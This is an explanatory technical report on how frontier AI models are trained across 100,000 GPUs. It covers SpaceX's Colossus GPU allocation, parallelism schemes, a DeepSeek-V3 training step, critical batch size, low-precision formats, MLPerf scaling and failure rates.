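The most complete public evidence of how an owner divides its GPUs comes from SpaceX. In late September, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 had about 780,000 GPUs: 550,000 at Colossus 2, and 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a later Hopper model) and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1. SpaceX has agreed to rent out more than half that number. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk pidió alquilar chips de otros para Grok* (2026), its contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers about 325,000 GPUs, and its contract with Google about 110,000. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that Anthropic first took all of Colossus 1 and that the rest of its share is at Colossus 2.

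Once SpaceX has delivered everything in those contracts, it has 345,000 of the 780,000 GPUs left for its own use. If Anthropic keeps all of Colossus 1, those 345,000 are all at Colossus 2. A training run there on the September hardware could then have used at most 345,000 of the site's 550,000 GPUs.

The actual runs must have been smaller, since SpaceX also uses Colossus 2 to run its chatbot, Grok. In early December Musk asked other companies to rent him GPUs for that work "so that we can focus all unrented Colossus 2 on training" (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*). He did not say how many GPUs were serving Grok's users. Cursor, a programming software company that SpaceX has acquired, also uses the site.

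The contracts also help in estimating the cost of a run. Google's payment of $920 million a month works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, and Anthropic's $1.25 billion at about $5.30. Infobae's estimate of the cost of Astra's run assumed $2.50 to $3.50. The contracts may cover more than GPU time, and Anthropic's payments may rise as SpaceX delivers more of the capacity, so these rates don't isolate the market price of GPU time. But Musk also said in December that rents were rising for large blocks of well-connected GPUs and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. An estimate based on small-order prices could therefore be too low for a run on 100,000 GPUs.

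Some of the remaining capacity goes to research and RL. Developers test changes to a model in many smaller experiments before committing to a large run, and RL may need GPUs to generate attempts while another model is in pretraining. Other GPUs are under repair or idle between jobs. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

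The GPUs at a site may not be able to work together. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. At Colossus 2, SpaceX has added GPUs in multiples of 110,000. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves* reports that Musk attributed this number to how many fibre-optic cables fit into a central switch. If so, a job on more than 110,000 GPUs would have to run across more than one of these groups. That is possible, but depends on the connections between the groups, which can't be determined from a GPU count.

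SpaceX's description of its "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" needs the same caution. The prospectus figure of about 1.0 gigawatt is the total for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which may not be able to work as one machine, though "coherent" suggests they can. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware also describes the mix of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 1 as inefficient for training Grok. If those reports are right, SpaceX had a gigawatt of hardware by the spring of 2026 but could not readily use all of it for one run.

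### What other developers have disclosed about their runs

SpaceX has not given the size of the Grok 5 training run at Colossus 2. Its June prospectus lists Grok 5 among the models whose training the site was "currently powering", but the passages on Grok 5 give no GPU count, duration or breakdown between pretraining and RL. In the same document, the company says it expects future models to grow to several trillion parameters. On its second-quarter earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said that Grok 5 should come out before the end of the year and that its training would include all the data the company has ever produced.

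The prospectus describes two clusters at Colossus 2 as already online, with 220,000 GPUs in total, and at least 220,000 more GPUs as not yet fully operational. The Grok 5 run could therefore have used at most about 220,000 Blackwell GPUs there before the expansion started up in June. It may have used far fewer, and SpaceX could have added GPUs later in the run.

Musk had earlier said, according to TweakTown, that more than 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at Colossus 1. That figure is the total for the site, and only about 30,000 of those GPUs were Blackwells. It does not show that any single Grok model used all of them at once, or how many were used for pretraining.

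Similarly, an exact GPU count for Prometheus would give only an upper limit on the number of GPUs Meta used to train Muse Spark, and only if Meta trained it there. The 4-bit format that NVIDIA documented for Nemotron 3 Ultra is useful for estimating how much arithmetic each GPU could do, but not how many GPUs NVIDIA used.

Counts of Blackwell GPUs also leave out much of the training of frontier models. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter more than Abilene. But the New Carlisle chips have a lower combined peak performance, at 818,000 H100-equivalents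 compared with Abilene's 1,019,000.

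## How one training job is spread over 100,000 GPUs

To train one model on 100,000 GPUs, the training software has to give each GPU a share of the work and combine the results at every step. How it divides the work determines how much data the GPUs exchange and limits how many of them one run can use efficiently. OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided the work for Astra. The best public example is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the original run, and NVIDIA has since published a layout for training the same model on Blackwell GPUs.

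### Why one GPU is not enough

One GPU has far too little memory to train a frontier model. Training has to store the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's data, as well as the activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that are kept until the backward pass uses them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the total for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in BF16 at about 12.9 terabytes, including 5.6 terabytes of activations. Each GB200 GPU has 186 usable gigabytes, so 70 of them could just about hold this.

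Training on one GPU would also take far too long. NVIDIA measured about 4,000 tokens per second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take a single GPU more than a century at that speed.

### Five ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a copy of the whole model and computes gradients from a different part of the batch, which is the text the model processes before each update. The groups then add up their gradients (an all-reduce) and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The sum involves a lot of data, but the GPUs need it only once per step, and they can start sending the gradients of the last layers while they are still computing those of earlier layers. To save memory, the groups can divide the optimiser's data among themselves. Each group then updates only some of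 the parameters and sends the results to the others.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. For example, two GPUs can multiply the same input by the left and right halves of a matrix, so each has half of the output. The GPUs have to combine such partial results several times in every layer, and they usually can't continue the calculation until they have. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, therefore recommends keeping this traffic on the fastest links. *NIXT* (2026) describes a run in which eight H100s in one server shared each matrix of a 340-billion-parameter model, and eight such servers held different layers. Each copy of the model took up 64 GPUs, so 2,048 GPUs held 32 copies.

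Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Each group of GPUs is a stage and passes its activations to the next. This sends little data compared with the other methods, so the stages can be in different racks. However, the last stage is idle until the first results reach it. To shorten the wait, the software cuts the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the step. For four stages, that is 43% with four microbatches and 2% with 128.

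Context parallelism splits a long text into stretches and gives one to each GPU. Most of the model processes each token separately, but attention relates each token to earlier ones, so the GPUs must exchange data about their stretches in every attention layer. NVIDIA recommends the method for texts of 8,000 tokens or more. Below 4,000 tokens, the exchange usually takes more time than the split saves.

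Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. In most layers of such a model, a small network called a router selects a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs, and each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the selected experts. This exchange is called an all-to-all because any GPU may have tokens for any other.

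| Method | What each GPU gets | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step | Between racks |
| Tensor | Part of each matrix | Partial results | Several times per layer | Inside the rack |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Activations | Once per microbatch at each boundary, in each pass | Between racks |
| Context | Part of each text | Data for attention | Every attention layer | Inside the rack where possible |
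| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens and the experts' results | Twice per expert layer, in each pass | Inside the rack |

Developers combine these methods, multiplying the number of GPUs needed. Splitting matrices four ways, texts two ways and layers four ways, with eight copies of the result, takes 4 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 256 GPUs. NVIDIA's software can also divide the same GPUs one way for attention and another for the experts, because the two need very different treatment.

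### One training step of DeepSeek-V3

To train DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, NVIDIA spreads one copy of the model over 256 GPUs, in four pipeline stages of 64. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one that processes every token. Within a stage, each GPU holds four of the 256 experts from every layer that has them. The 64 GPUs use data parallelism for attention, so each holds all of the stage's attention parameters and processes its own texts. The layout doesn't use tensor or context parallelism.

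A stage of 64 GPUs fits inside one NVL72 rack, with eight GPUs left over. If a developer keeps those as spares, it installs an eighth more GPUs than it trains on.

The step starts with a batch of 8,192 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 33.6 million tokens. Each GPU in the first stage receives 128 of the texts and processes them one at a time, so each text is a microbatch. In the first expert layer, the GPU computes attention for its text. The router then scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight.

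Next comes the all-to-all, in which all 64 GPUs send tokens to one another at the same time. Each token is now a list of 7,168 numbers, and its GPU sends it to the GPUs that hold its eight experts. On average, 63 out of 64 of these transfers go to another GPU, so each GPU sends about 4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 63/64 = 231 million numbers, or 462 megabytes at two bytes each. The experts process the tokens that arrive, and a second all-to-all returns the results to the GPUs the tokens came from, which add up the eight results for each token, weighted by the router's scores.

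The two exchanges take about 1 millisecond over NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GB200 clusters have a link of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for each GPU. That is twice the speed in NVIDIA's standard GB200 design, but the exchanges would take 9 milliseconds between racks. The layer's arithmetic for the same text takes about 5 milliseconds at one petaFLOP/s, so the GPUs would spend more time on communication than on computation.

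DeepSeek had this problem in its original run, which used 2,048 H800 GPUs, a Hopper model, in servers of eight. It had to spread each layer's experts over eight servers, so the exchanges took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers and overlapped the communication for one microbatch with the computation for another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says these changes hid almost all of the communication. On an NVL72 rack, the exchanges are short enough that this overlap is unnecessary, and NVIDIA's GB200 layout leaves it out.

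A step can also slow down when the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, because the other GPUs have to wait for that expert's GPU to finish. DeepSeek added a small bias to each expert's score. After every step, it lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones, which spread the tokens more evenly.

After the text passes through a stage's layers, the GPU sends 59 megabytes of activations to the next rack, about an eighth of what it sends in one all-to-all. NVIDIA's layout gives each rack four separate blocks of layers, so a text goes round the four racks four times, which reduces the idle time. After the last layer, the software computes the error, and the backward pass takes the same route in reverse with the same kinds of exchange. Each GPU handles about a quarter of the 58 expert layers. With four exchanges per layer for each of 128 microbatches, it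 takes part in about 7,400 all-to-alls per training step.

The GPUs sum the gradients only after this. The attention gradients come from all 64 GPUs in a stage, because each had the same attention parameters. An expert's gradients exist on only one GPU per copy of the model, so that GPU combines them only with those from its counterparts in other copies. The optimiser then updates the parameters and the next step begins.

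At NVIDIA's measured speed, the whole step takes about 33 seconds. Summing the gradients between racks takes roughly half a second, and most of this can happen during the backward pass, so data parallelism scales well at first. When NVIDIA scaled DeepSeek-V3 training from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed.

### Keeping 100,000 GPUs in step

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has room for 390 copies of this 256-GPU layout. All the copies have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single late transfer can leave GPUs idle across the whole job. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) puts the number of transfers in one step at many millions.

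The network at Abilene is meant to make late transfers rare. Araujo and colleagues describe the design for a cluster of this size. Switches with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second would need more than three layers to connect 100,000 GPUs at full speed. The engineers split each GPU's link into eight links of 100 gigabits per second, each going to a separate parallel network. Each switch can then provide 512 ports at that lower speed. In each network, a lower switch connects 256 GPUs to 256 upper switches, and each upper switch connects to 512 lower ones. Two layers can therefore connect 256 × 512 = 131,072 GPUs, and data passes through at most three switches. The measured delay was 5.1 microseconds between GPUs on the same lower switches and 6.5 microseconds between others. The network also spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths so that one congested link can't hold it up.

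Araujo and colleagues mention a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs during which four upper switches needed a reboot. OpenAI also mentions rebooting four such switches while training "a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and Codex". Both accounts appeared in May 2026 and almost certainly refer to the same run. Its size is consistent with Brockman's statement that Astra, four months later, was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs.

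### The limit set by batch size

If every copy of the model processes the same amount of text per step, doubling the number of copies doubles the tokens per update. The extra text helps at first, because gradients from a small batch depend heavily on which texts happen to be in it, and these random differences average out in a larger batch. Once the average is accurate enough, adding more text hardly changes the update.

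This happens at the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines it by fixing a target loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, and counting the steps needed to reach that loss with different batch sizes. Up to the critical size, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the number falls much more slowly.

*Power Lines* (2025) gives a formal version. Let *D*min be the smallest number of tokens that can reach the target loss and *S*min the smallest number of steps. The critical batch size *B*crit is *D*min/*S*min. In the usual model of this trade-off, a run with batches of *B* tokens needs

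- *D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit) tokens, and
- *S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*) steps.

A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch ten times larger, it needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of tokens. A developer who used ten times as many GPUs to process the larger batch would finish 45% sooner at best and use 5.5 times as much computation.

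The critical batch size grows during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with small batches at first and enlarged them as training went on. They reached a slightly lower loss than the model's original run with 43% fewer steps. DeepSeek similarly increased its batch size from 12.6 million to 62.9 million tokens over the first 469 billion tokens of training.

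The largest batch size that trains efficiently also grows with the total amount of training text, and depends much less on the size of the model. *Power Lines* cites an earlier estimate of 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the total number of training tokens. That gives about 35 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion, and about 87 million for a run on 100 trillion. The formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so it is a rough guide for frontier models, but DeepSeek's actual batch size was within a factor of two of the estimate.

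These figures make it hard to train DeepSeek-V3 on 100,000 GPUs. If each of the 390 copies processed 33.6 million tokens per step, as in NVIDIA's layout, each update would use 13.1 billion tokens, about 370 times the estimated critical batch size. The 14.8 trillion training tokens would run out after about 1,130 updates. DeepSeek's run made more than 235,000 updates and used the first 2,000 to raise the learning rate to its full value.

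The developer could instead keep the batch at DeepSeek's 62.9 million tokens and give each copy less text. The table shows both options for three assumed numbers of GPUs per copy.

| GPUs per copy | Copies on 100,000 GPUs | Tokens per update, at 33.6 million per copy | Texts per copy, if the batch stays at 62.9 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 390 | 13.1 billion | 39 |
| 1,024 | 97 | 3.3 billion | 158 |
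| 4,096 | 24 | 0.8 billion | 640 |

With 256 GPUs per copy, the 64 GPUs of the first stage would have only 39 texts to process, so 25 GPUs would be idle. Larger groups avoid this, but they split the same arithmetic into smaller pieces and require more communication. At 4,000 tokens per second per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would process the whole batch in 0.16 seconds, less than the half-second they need to sum the gradients.

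A model that does more arithmetic per token makes better use of such a cluster, because each step takes longer with the same batch. Training on much more text also helps, because it raises the critical batch size. The size of Astra's run suggests that Astra has many more active parameters than DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, was trained on far more text than DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, or both. This is only indirect evidence, since OpenAI could have accepted some inefficiency to finish sooner.

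### Reinforcement learning needs less coordination

In RL, many of the GPUs generate attempts at tasks, and each group can do this without exchanging anything with the others. Generating text also takes much less memory than training. In FP8, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, so eight GB200 GPUs can hold a copy with plenty of memory left for the text in progress, and 100,000 GPUs could run 12,500 separate copies.

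The generating GPUs send their graded attempts to a smaller set of training GPUs, which run forward and backward passes much as in pretraining and send back updated parameters. Each attempt is text, and even a long one takes up less than a megabyte. The updated parameters take up 671 gigabytes, but a link of 100 gigabits per second, an eighth of the bandwidth a single GPU has in OpenAI's clusters, could carry them in 54 seconds.

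Attempts vary greatly in length, so waiting for the slowest would leave many GPUs idle. Developers can avoid this by letting the generating GPUs continue with slightly outdated parameters, but the attempts then come from an older version of the model, which makes them less useful for improving the current one. How outdated the parameters can be depends on the training method.

In pretraining, all 100,000 GPUs contribute to the same update and need a fast shared network. In a reinforcement learning run of the same size, 90,000 GPUs might generate attempts at tasks while 10,000 update the model. The generating GPUs could be at other sites or of another type, and could switch to serving users when demand is high.

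The distinction mattered less when RL was a tiny part of training. Fine-tuning on example answers and RL together took 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, or 0.2%. In late 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* described training as a range of workloads with different requirements, including pretraining, RL and synthetic data generation, and no longer as a single job.

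### Training across buildings and sites

Astra's pretraining must have used at least three buildings, since it ran on more than 100,000 GPUs and each building at Abilene is designed for up to 50,000. The distance between them matters little on one campus, because light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond.

Extra switches and shared cables matter more. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, data takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same part of a building as to reach a GPU in the same rack. It takes 15 times as long to reach another part of the building and 30 times as long to reach another building. The GPUs can also send 2.8 times as much data as the links between buildings can carry. Meta accepted this because the methods that communicate most can be kept within a small area, and gradients don't need to arrive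 right away.

Meta's Prometheus cluster also spans several buildings in one region (Meta, 2026). According to Techstrong IT, the links between a pair of regions can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second. That would be enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send at 800 gigabits per second at once.

Distances of hundreds of kilometres add delays that more bandwidth cannot remove. In the best documented test, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a dense model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. The split run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed.

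NVIDIA did this by letting only data and pipeline parallelism cross between sites. Each site first summed its own gradients, then sent only the totals over the long link, in small pieces, while the GPUs continued to compute. Expert parallelism between sites would have been much slower. If each of the 7,400 all-to-alls in a DeepSeek-V3 step had to wait 10.5 milliseconds for data from the other site, the delays would add 78 seconds to a step that otherwise takes 33.

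The test shows that pretraining across distant sites works with about 3,000 GPUs. With thirty times as many, the batch can't grow in proportion, so each step would be shorter and the sites would have to exchange gradients much more often.

Another approach is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, each site takes many training steps on its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that keeping GPUs busy 95% of the time when training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps takes 198 gigabits per second between data centres with ordinary data parallelism, and 3.3 with the new method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It did as well on standard benchmarks as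 a model trained at a single data centre. But both models are far smaller than frontier models, and small losses in quality could matter more in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Microsoft presents its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as parts of one machine. In the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This could mean that a single pretraining run spans both sites, or that one site does the pretraining while the other generates attempts for RL. The second reading is plausible because Microsoft describes training as a mix of workloads.

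Much larger distributed runs are still hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run that would use data parallelism across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Ten gigawatts is about eight times the planned capacity of the Abilene campus, where OpenAI could still train Astra at a single site.

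## How much of the hardware's peak arithmetic is delivered

A cluster delivers only part of its peak arithmetic, even when every GPU is working on the same training step. NVIDIA's best published result for DeepSeek-V3 is probably about a third of the relevant peak, on only 256 GPUs. Larger clusters lose more to waiting and breakdowns.

### Utilisation

Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the rate of useful arithmetic in training as a share of the hardware's peak. For one GPU:

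MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (peak FLOP/s in a stated number format)

A GB200 GPU training DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active parameters) at 4,000 tokens per second does about 0.89 petaFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 18% of its dense FP8 peak of 5 petaFLOP/s.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the GPU does 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but only 6 count toward MFU. Counting the repeated work would raise the figure by a third.

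The percentage of peak also depends on the number format. NVIDIA reports a record 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s but does not state the format, so that speed could correspond to very different percentages.

| Format | Dense peak per GB300 GPU | Utilisation at 1.648 petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 66% |
| FP8 | 5 petaFLOP/s | 33% |
| NVFP4 | 15 petaFLOP/s | 11% |

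The FP8 figure is probably the right one, because CoreWeave, a cloud company, used MXFP8 when it ran a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on GB300s in June 2026. MXFP8 is a version of FP8 in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor.

A faster run can reach a lower percentage of peak. A GB300 delivers 1.65 petaFLOP/s at 33% of its FP8 peak, but 2.25 petaFLOP/s at 15% of its NVFP4 peak. A utilisation figure is therefore a poor guide to speed unless the number format is also given.

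Keeping some layers in higher precision slows training out of proportion to their share of the arithmetic. Suppose 85% of the arithmetic is in NVFP4 and 15% in BF16. Even with no waiting, a GB300 would average 1 ÷ (0.85/15 + 0.15/2.5) = 8.6 petaFLOP/s, because the BF16 part would take more than half the time. A GB200 would average 6.9 petaFLOP/s, so the GB300's 50% advantage in NVFP4 would shrink to about 24%.

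Software makes a large difference. On the GB300, new software raised the speed 1.5-fold in six months. NVIDIA has also measured 4,000 tokens per second on the earlier GB200, or about 890 teraFLOP/s, but it uses a lower GB200 figure, 606 teraFLOP/s, when it presents its record as nearly a threefold gain in one hardware generation.

NVIDIA reports that it recovered some of the time lost in DeepSeek-V3 training for the June 2026 benchmark. Overlapping communication between experts with computation made training 8% faster. Merging small operations, so that intermediate results stayed on the chip, and removing delays caused by the CPUs gained another 8%. Faster routing added 5%, and dividing layers more evenly between pipeline stages added 4%. If these gains multiply, they come to about 27% on the same hardware.

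### How low-precision training keeps its accuracy

Higher throughput in FP8 or NVFP4 is useful only if the model learns almost as well. FP8 training relies mainly on scaling. NVIDIA's FP8 baseline in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* used a separate scale factor for each 128 × 128 block of parameters and each group of 128 activations, so an extreme value could reduce precision only within its own block or group. The optimiser kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters so that small updates were not lost to rounding. DeepSeek tested its own FP8 method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and found that the loss differed from that of BF16 training by less than 0.25%.

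NVFP4 needs more elaborate measures because it has so few values. It has no value between 2 and 3, so ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2. If many gradients are off in the same direction, the errors build up over a million or more updates. Stochastic rounding instead turns 2.2 into 2 in 80% of cases and into 3 in 20%, so the average is right. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients, since the added randomness makes the forward pass less accurate.

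Outliers are another difficulty, because a single large number forces a large scale on its block and small numbers in the block round to zero. Before computing the parameters' gradients, NVIDIA's software applies a random Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts 16 numbers in different combinations. A block with one 8 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers that are all 2 or −2. The software transforms both of the matrices being multiplied, so the transforms cancel out in the product.

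NVIDIA uses one scale for each 16 × 16 square of parameters so that the forward and backward passes round each parameter the same way. The forward pass reads a matrix of parameters along its rows, and the backward pass reads it along its columns. If each scale covered a block that followed the direction of reading, the gradients would be computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. When NVIDIA removed any one of these measures partway through training the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss got worse.

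Agrusa and colleagues later replaced some of these measures with a combination of random rotations and a correction to the scale factors, which keeps the gradients right on average with less random error than stochastic rounding. They also let the software choose between two scales for some blocks. Their recipe narrowed the gap from BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 points on a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

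| Source | Model | Tokens in NVFP4 | Compared with | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly over 1.5% at the end |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% at the end |
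| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | copies switched to BF16 | under 0.4% on average |

Even small gaps in loss like these can take a lot of extra training to close. NVIDIA also trained the 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, and ended with a gap of about 2.5% from BF16, one percentage point more than with NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. The gap between NVFP4 and BF16 may likewise cancel part of NVFP4's gain in speed. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls, removes much of the gap.

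The Nemotron result is the most relevant to frontier models because of its scale, but its comparison is weaker than the others because the BF16 copies started from the NVFP4 model's parameters and ran for less than 0.4% of the full run. The copies that branched off after 5 and 10 trillion tokens ended with loss gaps of 0.33% and 0.34%. The copy that branched off after 16 trillion ended with a gap of 0.03%, but by then training had become unstable in both formats and the two losses were rising together, so the small gap is not evidence of accuracy. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic alone was not keeping it going.

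Short tests are a poor way to choose a format for a long run. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a recipe that cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%, but the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

NVIDIA published the Nemotron report in June 2026, so a developer could have trained a large model mostly in NVFP4 by the time of Astra's run. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained Astra that way.

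### Scaling in the MLPerf benchmark

The 2026 MLPerf rounds measured training speed on thousands of Blackwell GPUs. In June, MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, added DeepSeek-V3 as the benchmark's largest task (MLCommons, 2026). Participants train the model only partially, which takes a few minutes on the largest clusters, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*.

CoreWeave submitted results for three sizes of GB300 cluster. Hardwareluxx also lists times for GB200 clusters of the same sizes, though it mislabels the minutes as seconds. In the table, scaling efficiency is the ideal time divided by the actual time. The ideal time starts from the result for 2,048 GPUs and halves each time the number of GPUs doubles.

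| GPUs | GB300 time | GB300 scaling efficiency | GB200 time | GB200 scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 100% | 7.84 minutes | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 90% | 4.83 minutes | 81% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 69% | 3.34 minutes | 59% |

Across CoreWeave's range of cluster sizes, four times as many GPUs made training 2.7 times as fast, so the task used 46% more GPU time. CoreWeave calls its scaling "near-linear" in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), where participants describe their own entries, but that is fair only for the first doubling. Cisco reports a similar loss on other language models, with an efficiency of about 76–80% when it doubled the number of GPUs.

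The GB300 clusters were 1.4 to 1.65 times as fast as the GB200 clusters, although the two chips have the same FP8 peak. The benchmark times don't show how much of the difference came from the GB300's extra memory, power and bandwidth between racks, and how much from better software.

### Why a short benchmark scales worse than a real run

The benchmark fixes the amount of learning, so each GPU has less to do as the cluster grows. Communication and the short waits at the start and end of each pipeline pass don't shrink in proportion. A participant can keep the GPUs busy by processing more text per update, but beyond the critical batch size, training then needs more tokens in total.

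CoreWeave's times roughly fit a formula with a fixed part of about 0.75 minutes and another part of 4.8 minutes that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives 0.85 minutes and an efficiency of 13%. Nobody would use 100,000 GPUs for such a small job. In a real run, the developer can choose a larger model and more training text, which give each GPU more arithmetic to do between exchanges. Delays that occur once hardly matter in a run of several weeks, but delays that recur at every step still do.

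When the work grows with the cluster, efficiency losses can be very small, at least on modest numbers of GPUs. NVIDIA's test reached 98.5% efficiency on 1,024 GPUs. A benchmark result near 69% on 8,192 GPUs therefore doesn't imply that Astra's run was even less efficient, though NVIDIA's much smaller test doesn't show that the run was efficient.

Benchmark times also depend on training settings unrelated to the hardware. On a single GB300 rack, HPE took 475 minutes to complete the task with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Shortening the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its full value, cut the time to 158 minutes, and using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50, though the rack's peak was unchanged. HPE entered the faster runs in the benchmark's Open division, which allows such changes.

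### The November round and Vera Rubin

The two largest entries in the November 2026 MLPerf round each used 10,240 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). NVIDIA ran one on GB300s, and Microsoft Azure ran the other on GB200s. OpenAI gave a GPU count about ten times as large for Astra, so even the largest public benchmark doesn't test performance at that scale.

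The round also included the first results for Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. On 1,024 GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes with Rubin and 8.03 minutes with GB300s, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. Rubin's scaling efficiency was about 97% between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. A Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs, but NVLink gives each GPU 3.6 TB/s, twice as much as in a Blackwell rack.

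DeepSeek-V3 showed the largest gain of the seven tasks. On the other six, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU, and the new RL task was at the low end, at 1.4. CoreWeave advertises a 2.7-fold speedup for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, but that compares Rubin with the older GB200. CoreWeave's Rubin run took 17.65 minutes, while NVIDIA's took about 16 minutes on the same number of GPUs.

### Failures and the share of time a cluster does useful work

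MFU normally describes a job while it is running. Effective training time is the share of total time in which the job makes progress that is not later lost. A run with 33% MFU and 90% effective training time delivers about 30% of the hardware's peak over its whole length.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains that a single failure can stop the whole job because all the GPUs contribute to each update. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes.

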